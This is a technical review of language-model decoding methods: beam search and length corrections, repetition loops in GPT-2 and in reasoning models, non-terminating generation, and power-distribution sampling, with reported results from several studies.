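With a narrow beam, any reward between 0.20 and 0.45 works, and tuning might settle on 0.25. At that setting, a wide beam returns the half-missing translation because it scores −2.5, while the best translation scores −3.0. A reward of 0.35 would work for both beams, but tuning with only the narrow beam would give no reason to prefer it. A still wider beam may also find padded texts with higher scores, which lowers the upper limit on the reward.

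One way to make the size of the reward less critical is to stop adding it once a text reaches its expected length. Padding beyond that length then brings no reward, so the reward no longer has an upper limit and can safely be large. Yang and colleagues tested this bounded word reward, estimating the expected length from the length of the source. They also tested BP-Norm, which normalises for length and adds the logarithm of BLEU's penalty for short outputs, using a predicted length in place of the reference's.

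| Scoring method | BLEU, width about 15 | BLEU, width about 40 | Length relative to reference, width about 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | 34.07 | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation, better stopping rule | 35.00 | 35.14 | 0.91 |
| Bounded word reward of 1.3 | 35.76 | 35.98 | 0.98 |
| BP-Norm | 35.84 | 36.22 | 0.99 |

The plain beam of width 5 scored 32.88 on the same test. A single bounded reward of 1.3 worked at both widths, probably because it had no upper limit. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how the best reward changes with width, and a width of 40 is far below the hundreds at which other models' output became very poor.

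The second row of the table shows that the stopping rule matters too. Plain log-probability can only fall as a text grows, so the search can stop safely once a finished text leads the ranking. With a normalised score, an unfinished text could still overtake the finished one. Continuing the search until no unfinished text could do so added about 0.9 BLEU.

### The even-information objective

Length corrections treat beam search as a flawed way of finding the most probable text and try to repair the score. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira instead asked what score beam search would maximise exactly. For greedy decoding, they start from the surprisal $u_t$ of each token and subtract a penalty:

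$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\right)^2$$

The term in brackets is the size of the discrepancy at step $t$, which Cohen and Beck also measured. When $\lambda$ is 0, the best text under this score is the mode. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, no text with a discrepancy can have the best score, so the best text is the greedy one.

For a beam of width $K$, the score applies to a set $Y$ of $K$ texts:

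$$\log p(Y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t(Y_t) - \min_{Y'} u_t(Y')\right)^2$$

Here $Y_t$ is the set after $t$ steps, $u_t$ is the surprisal summed over the set, and the minimum is taken over all sets of $K$ texts that the search could have kept at that step. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the best set becomes the one that beam search returns.

Squaring makes the penalty for one large discrepancy much greater than for several small ones. Choosing *venu* after *comment* incurs 100 times the penalty of choosing *est*. If the good translation in the copying example uses the most probable token at every step, a $\lambda$ of 0.012 is enough for it to score higher than the copy. In the toy model, a full text scores higher than the blank once $\lambda$ reaches 0.83.

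Meister and colleagues connect the penalty with uniform information density, a theory from cognitive science that speakers who can say something in several ways prefer the one that spreads information most evenly. For example, English speakers can ask "How big is the family you cook for?" or "How big is the family that you cook for?" Without "that", the word "you" both signals a new clause and begins its content. Including "that" spreads this information over two words. A text with one very improbable token and a run of near-certain ones spreads information unevenly, and Meister and colleagues propose that beam search works well because it avoids such texts.

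They tested the idea on German-English and English-French translation. First they ran exact search on the penalised score for a range of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ increased, BLEU rose from the unpenalised mode's poor score to nearly that of the best beam search, and the standard deviation of surprisal within a sentence fell. They describe the relationship between even surprisal and BLEU as strong.

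They then added several penalties for uneven or high surprisal to beam search. On 1,000 English-French sentences, plain beam search scored 36.42 at a width of 5, 32.83 at 100 and 14.66 at 500. At a width of 500, the alternatives they tried, which included length normalisation and a combination of penalties, all scored between 35.11 and 36.35.

The mathematical result is a weaker explanation than it may appear. Any procedure exactly solves some penalised problem, because one can define a penalty that is zero on what the procedure returns and positive on everything else. The beam penalty is defined directly in terms of the sets that beam search could keep at each step, so it redescribes the algorithm. Language researchers have used beam search since the 1970s because it saves computation, and a rationale found decades later need not be the reason it works. *On the Depth between Beam Search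 and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023) presents the link with evenness as a hypothesis.

The experiments are stronger evidence, but they don't rule out explanations other than evenness. A higher $\lambda$ makes sentences more even and also stops the search from returning short and empty ones, so length could explain much of the correlation between evenness and BLEU. Length normalisation, which ignores evenness, also prevented the collapse at a beam width of 500.

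The two penalties that measured evenness most directly, the variance of surprisal and the difference in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, helped least. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because neither penalises high surprisal itself. In the toy model, a variance penalty can never put a full text ahead of the blank, because the blank has only one token and so its surprisal has zero variance. The sequence of 100 heads from the biased coin also has zero variance in surprisal.

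A narrower claim fits all these results better. Beam search avoids texts that lose a lot of log-probability early and make up for it later, and in translation such texts are often truncated or copied from the source. This claim doesn't depend on whether readers prefer information to be spread evenly.

### Where beam search stands now

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues recommend beam search for tasks with fairly predictable output lengths, such as translation and summarisation. They consider it less suitable for dialogue and stories, and warn that it tends to produce repetitive text. Cohen and Beck's comparison of beam widths is consistent with this advice, since the input largely determines the appropriate output length in all their tasks.

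Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*, give a more general rule. When a model's test data resemble its training data and the goal hasn't changed, they find that more probable outputs are also better and that the choice of decoder makes no significant difference, so one may as well keep beam search. When the goal has changed, for example from writing plausible text to writing text that isn't toxic, they recommend adding a second model that estimates how good each partial text will be once finished. Beam search can then look ahead, which it normally can't do, and optimise for something other than probability.

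There is less evidence for large general-purpose models. Llama 2 did well with beam search on translation and similar tasks, but Zenn and Geiping tested newer models only with narrow beams. The studies that widened the beam into the hundreds used models trained for a single task, so we can't infer from them the width at which a current assistant would start returning empty outputs.

Better search probably wouldn't help in open-ended writing. *Investigating Label Bias in Beam Search for Open-ended Text Generation* (2020) found that a dialogue model gave its own beam search outputs far higher probabilities than human replies, and it attributes the degenerate outputs to the model's errors. But a perfectly calibrated model would also give most human replies a lower probability than its mode, so the gap in probability need not be a model error in the strict sense.

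Readers also rate such text poorly. In the ratings that Garcés Arias and colleagues analysed, beam search scored 2.00 out of 5, lower than even contrastive search, which penalises repetition and scored 2.30. Human text averaged only 3.26, so the raters were strict.

Beam search output is also the easiest to recognise as machine text. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human from machine text using only how predictable and how varied the words were. Given a human text and a beam search text, a classifier would rank the beam search text as more machine-like 99.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for top-k sampling. The beams in that experiment were between 3 and 50 wide, so the result doesn't depend on the very wide beams that produce blank texts.

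## Why narrow decoding falls into repetition

Greedy decoding and narrow beam search often fall into repetition when generating open-ended text. In one case, a greedy decoder continuing an article about the Moon wrote that the South Crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then kept repeating that sentence.

A loop produced by greedy decoding shows only that each of its tokens ranked first at its step, not that the loop is the mode. In the toy model, greedy decoding never finds the mode. Although there is plenty of evidence that greedy decoders loop, there is very little evidence about whether modes are loops, and some of it suggests they are not.

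### GPT-2's loops

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues made the problem widely known in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They gave a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoder. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean probability of the tokens.

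| Source of text | Perplexity | Repetitive continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |

At these perplexities, 200 tokens of greedy output have a log-probability of about −81, compared with about −503 for 200 tokens of human text. So human text is far from the most probable text of its length. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the same gap appears with the biased coin, where nobody is trying to be informative.

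A loop isn't necessarily the mode. In the same comparison, a beam of width 32 responded to a prompt about unicorns in the Andes by repeating the name of a Mexican university until the end of the text. With a width of 64 or more, this model and one twice its size both stopped immediately. The wider search had apparently found that the empty text was more probable than the loop. Exact search on other models also often found that the mode was empty, although some of LLaMA's modes repeated the prompt.

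A loop might still be the most probable text of a fixed length, such as 200 tokens. Nobody has checked this by exact search. The fixed-length searches by Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens, which is too short for a sentence to repeat.

### Why each repetition costs less

Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase became more probable each time it was repeated. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, even random ones.

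Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.4. If it repeats the sentence, the mean rises to 0.7, then 0.9, then 0.97, and stays at 0.99 from the fifth copy on. Compare this with a varied text in which every sentence has a mean of 0.4. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is the one that experiments find.)

| Sentence | Mean token probability in the loop | Total log-probability, loop | Total log-probability, varied text |
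|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −9.2 | −9.2 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −12.7 | −18.3 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −13.8 | −27.5 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −14.1 | −36.7 |
| 5 | 0.99 | −14.2 | −45.8 |
| 20 | 0.99 | −15.7 | −183.3 |

After 20 sentences, the loop is about 10⁷³ times as probable as the varied text. The last 16 copies together reduce the loop's probability by a smaller factor than the second copy alone did.

The loop still has to end before it counts as a complete text. If the next token of the loop has a probability of 0.99, the end token has at most 0.01, which lowers the log-probability by at least another 4.6, to −20.3 or lower. If the end token has a probability of 0.05 after the first sentence, stopping there gives a more probable text, with a log-probability of −12.2. Because a loop that is very likely to continue is unlikely to end at any given token, it can be much more probable than other texts of 200 tokens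 and still less probable than a short text when any length is allowed.

### How strong the feedback is

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the feedback directly in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fed it sentences repeated up to 100 times. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 made of random tokens. For every token, they compared its probability in each copy with its probability in the original sentence.

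After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens became more probable, including those in the random sentences. Token probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off, as did the share of tokens that greedy decoding would have chosen.

The effect was stronger for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Random sentences differ from real ones in many ways, so Xu and colleagues also divided the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by initial probability and found the same pattern. Greedy decoding favours high-probability sentences. Sampling tends to produce less probable ones, and it also breaks a loop whenever it draws a different token.

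Even a perfectly calibrated model can show this feedback. Suppose that one document in 10,000 consists of a single sentence repeated throughout, and that in all other documents a sentence repeats the previous one 0.02% of the time, the rate Xu and colleagues give for Wikitext-103. After two copies in a row, a calibrated model would give a third copy a probability of about one-third. After three copies, it would give a fourth a probability above 0.999.

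It would also give the second copy a probability of only 0.0003, so the feedback is a better explanation of why loops continue than of why they start. A loop could plausibly start with a common opening word. The sentence about the crater begins with "The", which is a likely first word for any sentence in the article. Once the decoder has written "The", the new sentence matches the start of the old one, and each further match makes copying more probable. The 90% figure mostly measures this later stage, because it averages over all the tokens in a sentence, and most of them come after the copying has begun.

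### Training against repetition

*Learning to Break the Loop* also proposes a fix called DITTO, which fine-tunes the model on artificially repeated sentences so that each token's probability moves towards a fixed fraction of its value in the previous copy. For the Wikipedia model, the fraction was one-half, so repetition became less probable with each copy.

With greedy decoding, DITTO cut the share of duplicate sentences from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the share of duplicate four-word strings from 44.2% to 22.0%. In human text, these shares were 0.01% and 1.1%. The model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged it.

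An earlier method trains the model to assign lower probability to tokens that have already appeared. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) argues for changing the model because sampling reduces repetition but the texts the model scores highest are still repetitive, and tasks such as translation still rely on beam search. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a stronger version of this method reduced duplicate four-word strings to 7.6%, but the output usually had little to do with the prompt.

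Changing the decoder worked better than either method. With top-p sampling at 0.9 from the original model, and no extra training, 1.4% of four-word strings were duplicates, close to the human rate. Repetition still made further repetition more likely, but the sampler rarely followed a repeated phrase long enough for the effect to build up.

### Text that never ends

A loop can also go on forever, even if the model assigns endless text a probability of zero. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.50 to the token "a", 0.49 to "b" and 0.01 to the end token at every step. Plain sampling from this model stops after 100 steps on average, and only about one sample in 23,000 runs for more than 1,000 steps. Greedy decoding writes "a" forever. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ and top-p sampling at 0.9 both discard the end token at every step, so they produce an endless random mixture of "a"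 and "b".

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, prove that this can happen with neural networks. If a network's internal values are bounded, as they are in most common designs, the end token's probability never falls below some positive number $\xi$. The probability that plain sampling is still going after $t$ steps is then at most

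$$(1-\xi)^t$$

which shrinks to zero. They then construct a network of this kind in which the end token always ranks last. Any decoder that leaves out at least the lowest-ranked token at every step can never stop. This covers greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p sampling, except at settings so wide that they keep every token.

The proof shows only that such a model exists, so Welleck and colleagues tested whether trained models behave this way. They trained small recurrent networks on Wikipedia sentences and had them generate up to 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Greedy decoding failed to finish for 12.35% of prompts with the simpler network and 1.53% with the better one. Beam search with a width of 4 reduced these rates to 0.25% and zero, and plain sampling always finished.

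They also fine-tuned a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and 37.91% of its greedy continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. Some of those might have ended later, but the real continuations were rarely anywhere near that long.

One repair is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step of top-k or top-p sampling. Its probability is then at least as high as in the model, so the text must eventually end. This doesn't help greedy decoding, which considers only the most probable token.

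For greedy decoding, they changed the model so that the end token's probability can only rise. After $t$ steps it is at least

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number chosen in advance. Once this passes one-half, the end token must rank first. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, greedy decoding has to stop by step 693. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the guarantee only takes effect after about 6,900 steps, which explains why a few outputs at that setting still ran past the 1,500-token limit.

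The version for GPT-2 used $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, which forces an ending by step 277, and every continuation finished. But perplexity on human text rose from 20.92 to 27.25. This large increase is unsurprising, because the model's ending probability can only rise, while in real text an ending is likely after a full stop and very unlikely in the middle of the next sentence.

Text that comes to an end can still be repetitive. One of the repaired models wrote "the Order of the" eight times in a row, moved on to "the Republic of the", and stopped at "the British Empire".

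### Loops in reasoning models

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. They drew 20 responses for each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

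Most of these models are distilled, meaning developers trained them on the written reasoning of another model, called the teacher. All nine models looped under greedy decoding.

| Model | Greedy responses that looped |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
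| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Under a looser criterion, a string of ten tokens appearing ten times, the figure for QwQ-32B rises from 4% to 49%, but when Pipis and colleagues read the extra responses, nearly all of them harmlessly reused a mathematical expression. Small changes to the 30-token criterion made little difference. Greedy decoding has no randomness apart from small numerical differences between runs, so the 20 greedy responses to a problem are far from independent, and the effective sample size is closer to 60 than to 1,200.

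Harder problems usually caused more loops. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models were the exceptions because they often found the answer and then kept repeating text that introduced it, which happened more on problems they could solve.

Pipis and colleagues infer that imperfect learning is a main cause of looping. A student model that had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop only as often as the teacher, but the student OpenThinker3 1.5B looped more than seven times as often.

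### When the next step is hard to learn

Their first explanation is that a model may struggle to learn which step makes progress, but easily learn a step that goes back, such as restating the problem. They call the result risk aversion, though averaging alone can produce it, without the model having any attitude to risk.

Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and goes back with probability $p$. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives going back a probability $q_0$ and the $n$ forward steps $q_1$ to $q_n$, its average log-loss is

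$$-p \log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_i$$

The student's expected log-loss is lowest at $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$ (Proposition 3.1 in the paper). Minimising log-loss always makes the student match the frequencies averaged over all the situations.

With $p = 0.3$, the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7, so greedy decoding from the teacher never goes back. A student that splits this 0.7 evenly between two possible forward steps gives each 0.35, so greedy decoding still moves forward, though it picks the right step only half the time. With three possible forward steps, each gets 0.23, and with five, each gets 0.14, so going back, still at 0.3, becomes the most probable single step even though moving forward has a total probability of 0.7. If going back leads to the same choice again, greedy decoding keeps going back forever. Plain sampling would go back ten times in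 a row only about once in 170,000 attempts.

This student is calibrated but has failed to learn a distinction. Greedy decoding turns that failure into a loop because it compares the undivided 0.3 with each small share of the 0.7.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter Transformer on walks through small graphs. Each walk had to go from a start point to a junction, choose one of five paths and reach a goal at the end of it. At every point the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The right path is hard to choose because the model must look ahead to see where each one leads. (The figures here and below come from the corrected version of the paper, after the team retrained models affected by a padding bug.)

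Greedy decoding mostly looped between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice of path. When the paths were shorter, the model learned the right choice and the loops almost disappeared.

### When the same error comes back

The second explanation doesn't need a hard choice. In another version of the task, the training walks chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was wrong. The ideal model gives each path a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the junction. The trained model came close to this, but it tended to favour the same path each time it returned, so greedy decoding kept choosing that path. On average, each walk took its most-visited path 11.84 times, and only 44.43% of walks reached the goal.

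The model's second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60.29% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never takes that path, so the model copying its earlier choice can't fully explain this consistency.

These loops seem to come at least as much from greedy decoding as from the model. A perfect model would have an exact five-way tie at every visit, and a decoder that always broke the tie the same way would loop forever. When the training walks were changed to be slightly less likely to choose a path they had already tried, greedy decoding never revisited a path and always reached the goal.

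In a third experiment, Pipis and colleagues reproduced the feedback that Xu and colleagues had measured. They returned to the first task and made one in every 1,000 training walks an endless loop between the start and the junction. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those walks it stayed roughly level or fell. Rare loops in the training data are therefore enough to produce the feedback, as the calculation with repeated documents suggests.

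Real reasoning is harder to analyse, but some of it fits this explanation. On a problem about arranging 12 letters into two-letter words, the student, OpenThinker3 1.5B, kept restating that each word is in alphabetical order. The team cut the response off just before the final loop and had the student and teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful new idea. On another problem, the team cut the response off after the student had already looped several times. The teacher's greedy continuations all got stuck too, so a bad enough context can apparently trap even a better model.

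### Raising the temperature

Looping fell in all nine models as the temperature rose, and largely disappeared at high temperatures. But Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it reduces looping without correcting the learning error.

In the graph experiments, sampling at a temperature of 1 stopped the looping, but it didn't help the model choose the right path where it hadn't learned which path to take. In a version of the hard task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model succeeded 72.25% of the time and needed 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the task with the random choice of path, where the errors were small, the averages were almost the same, at 29.6 and 29.9 steps. The OpenThinker3 students look more like the first case, since at high temperatures they still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

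Most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, according to Pipis and colleagues, who cite the published instructions for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) lists the recommended temperatures for three models from 2025 as 0.6 for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B and 1 for GPT-OSS-20B. Developers give this advice partly to avoid loops and partly because they want the model to explore different lines of reasoning.

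## Low temperature applied to tokens and to whole texts

The temperatures that developers recommend apply to one token at a time. A low temperature makes the likelier tokens even more likely at every step, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for the likelier texts. At a low token temperature, the toy model almost never produces the blank text, while applying the same exponent to whole texts makes almost every output blank.

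### How the two differ

Both operations use an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, which corresponds to a temperature of $\tau = 1/\alpha$. Token-level temperature raises each next-token probability to this power and renormalises at every step:

$$q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}$$

Sequence-level sharpening raises the probability of each complete text to the power and renormalises once, over all texts:

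$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{\alpha}}$$

Researchers call $\pi_\alpha$ the power distribution.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the two differ with an example of just four texts. The first token is A or B, with a probability of 0.5 each. The two texts that start with A have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the two that start with B have 0.25 each. At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of the four probabilities are 0.01, 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.295, so sharpening whole texts gives A a total probability of

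$$\frac{0.01 + 0.16}{0.295} = 0.576$$

No token-level temperature can produce this result, even one that changes at each step. The options for the first token are equally probable, and raising equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal.

| Text | Model | Token temperature 0.5 | Whole texts, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then the less likely token | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.034 |
| A, then the likelier token | 0.40 | 0.471 | 0.542 |
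| B, then either token (each) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.212 |

The difference comes from the normalisers. Multiplying the token-level probabilities gives a text the probability $p(y)^\alpha / \prod_t Z_t$. The normaliser $Z_t$ is near 1 when the model is almost certain of the next token and small when many tokens are plausible. Dividing by it therefore favours texts that contain uncertain steps, compared with the power distribution. In the example, the second normaliser is 0.68 after A and 0.5 after B.

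To sample from the power distribution one token at a time, a decoder would have to account for what could follow each token. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the rule. After a partial text $h$, the next token $v$ has probability

$$\pi_\alpha(v \mid h) \;\propto\; p(v \mid h)^{\alpha} \sum_{u} p(u \mid h, v)^{\alpha}$$

where $u$ runs over every possible continuation. The sum is large when a token leads to a few probable continuations and small when it leads to many improbable ones. Token-level temperature leaves the sum out. For a long text it has far too many terms to compute.

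Zenn and Geiping show that applying low temperature to each token and applying it to the whole text agree only if the product of the normalisers is the same along every path. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time meets this condition if the number of flips is fixed. At an exponent of 2, either operation raises the chance of heads to 69%, so typical sequences of 100 flips have about 69 heads.

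### Opposite effects on the toy model

The toy model's first step has three options: the end token with probability 0.0001, and 0 and 1 with 0.49995 each. A token temperature of 0.5 changes the probability of the end token to

$$\frac{0.0001^2}{0.0001^2 + 2 \times 0.49995^2} \approx 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 2 in 100 million. The later choices are even, so they don't change.

If we square the probabilities of whole texts instead, the blank has a weight of $10^{-8}$. The $2^{100}$ full texts have a combined weight of $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$, because squaring makes their tiny probabilities far smaller. The blank then has all but about 8 parts in $10^{23}$ of the probability.

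| Exponent | Temperature | Blank outputs, token-level | Blank outputs, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 1 in 23,000 | 3.9% |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 1 in 36,000 | 45% |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 1 in 55,000 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 50 million | Practically all |

The tipping point is the exponent at which the blank and the full texts have equal weight:

$$\left(10^{-4}\right)^{\alpha} = 2^{100(1-\alpha)}, \quad\text{so}\quad \alpha = \frac{69.3}{69.3 - 9.2} = 1.15$$

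Longer texts bring it closer to 1. If the full texts had 1,000 tokens, an exponent of 1.013 would be enough.

Low token temperature even slightly lowers the average log-probability of the toy model's output, from −69.309 to −69.315, because it removes the occasional blank, which is the most probable text. Zenn and Geiping prove that sequence-level sharpening can't do this, because the average log-probability under the power distribution never falls as the exponent rises.

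### The objective behind each

Zenn and Geiping also show that the power distribution is the best solution to a trade-off between probability and variety. Among all distributions $q$ over whole texts, it maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(y)\right] + \frac{1}{\alpha} H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. To see why, write out the entropy and collect the terms:

$$J(q) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)^\alpha} = -\frac{1}{\alpha} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\alpha) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_y p(y)^\alpha$$

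The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only when $q = \pi_\alpha$.

Token-level temperature solves the same problem one step at a time. Ji and colleagues derive it as the distribution over the next token that maximises the expected score plus $\tau$ times the entropy. With log-probabilities as the scores, the objective at each step is

$$\sum_v q(v) \log p(v \mid y_{<t}) + \tau H(q)$$

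In the toy model, optimising each step separately gives a worse result than optimising over whole texts. With an entropy weight of 0.5, always returning the blank scores −9.2 over whole texts, with no entropy. Spreading the probability evenly over the full texts scores −69.3 + 0.5 × 69.3 = −34.7, so the blank is better. At the first step alone, stopping also scores −9.2, but an even choice between 0 and 1 scores −0.69 + 0.35 = −0.35, so continuing is better. Each of the other 99 choices lowers the score by another 0.35, bringing the total to the same −34.7, but the objective for the first step doesn't include those later reductions.

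With a weight of 1, plain sampling solves both problems. As the weight approaches zero, only the log-probability matters, so sequence-level sharpening converges on the mode and token-level temperature converges on greedy decoding. In the toy model, the mode is the blank, while greedy decoding produces a full text.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with a given entropy, a power distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model. If KL divergence is the measure of faithfulness, sharpening whole texts is therefore the most faithful way to give up a fixed amount of variety. As the toy model shows, a distribution that is faithful in this sense can still consist almost entirely of blanks.

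### Sampling from the power distribution

Zhang and colleagues avoided the intractable sum with a decoder called selective sampling. It draws a plain sample and keeps it with a probability proportional to $p(y)^{\alpha-1}$, so the samples it keeps follow $p(y)^\alpha$. It also throws away any sample whose log-probability is above a cutoff $c$, which they placed where crowdworkers' ratings began to fall. It keeps each of the others with probability

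$$e^{(\alpha-1)(\log p(y) - c)}$$

At an exponent of 2 and their cutoff of −58, it would keep only one in 22,000 samples with a log-probability of −68. In the toy model, any cutoff between −69.3 and −9.2 would exclude the blank, and sharpening would then have no effect because the full texts are all equally probable.

Selective sampling did poorly in the researchers' human ratings, even with the most probable texts removed. They suggest that token-by-token decoders may capture some structure that a global decoder misses. This fits the earlier finding that raters preferred samples drawn at a low token temperature to plain samples with the same total log-probability.

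Interest in the power distribution revived when Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used it on reasoning problems. Some researchers believe that reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on rewards for correct answers, mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favours. If so, sharpening the base model directly might bring similar gains without training. Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings method, which starts with one text and repeatedly proposes changes to it:

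1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a token temperature of $1/\alpha$. The exponent is 4, so the temperature is 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it at the same temperature.
3. Accept the new version or go back to the old one, according to the rule below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

With proposals drawn at this temperature, the general acceptance rule simplifies to a comparison of normalisers over the rewritten part. The probability of accepting the new version is

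$$\min\left(1, \; \frac{\prod_{\text{new}} Z_t}{\prod_{\text{old}} Z_t}\right)$$

so the sampler tends to keep rewrites in which the model was more certain at each step. In the four-text example, it always accepts a change from B to A, and it accepts a change from A to B with probability 0.5/0.68 = 0.74. In the long run 57.6% of its texts start with A, as they should.

The repeated rewriting is slow. Karan and Du calculate that their sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens, the average length on one mathematics benchmark. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the waste to choosing at random where to rewrite. The power distribution differs from the model's own distribution mainly at a few uncertain decision points, so they concentrate the rewriting there.

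*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) removes the rewriting. It samples possible continuations to estimate the missing sum over the future, then uses that estimate to adjust the current choice. The paper reports that this cuts running time more than tenfold.

In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) use a particle method, which extends many candidate texts in parallel. At each step, the algorithm samples one more token for each candidate at temperature $1/\alpha$ and multiplies the candidate's weight by $Z_t$. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops others. It outputs one candidate, drawn with probability proportional to its final weight. They prove that sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ is the only proposal based on past tokens alone for which the change in weight doesn't depend on which token is drawn.

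### Reported gains on reasoning

Karan and Du tested three models on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). They compared the models using their sampler with versions of the same models trained with RL on mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Plain sampling | Low token temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
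| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, power sampling beat low token temperature by between 1.5 and 7.1 points.

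These are large gains over plain sampling, but ordinary low-temperature sampling accounts for 63% to 77% of the improvement on MATH500. The more compute-intensive method adds the remaining 3 to 8 points.

The largest gain, 51.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, depends on a very low starting score. Karan and Du measured 21.3% for plain sampling, while Azizi and colleagues measured 51.8% for the same model. For Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du measured 32.9% and Azizi and colleagues 64.0%. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler raised Karan and Du's score by 29 points, but it raised Azizi and colleagues' score by only 12, to 76.2%. Differences in the prompts or in how code was extracted from the answers may explain the discrepancy. The two papers' MATH500 figures for these models agree closely.

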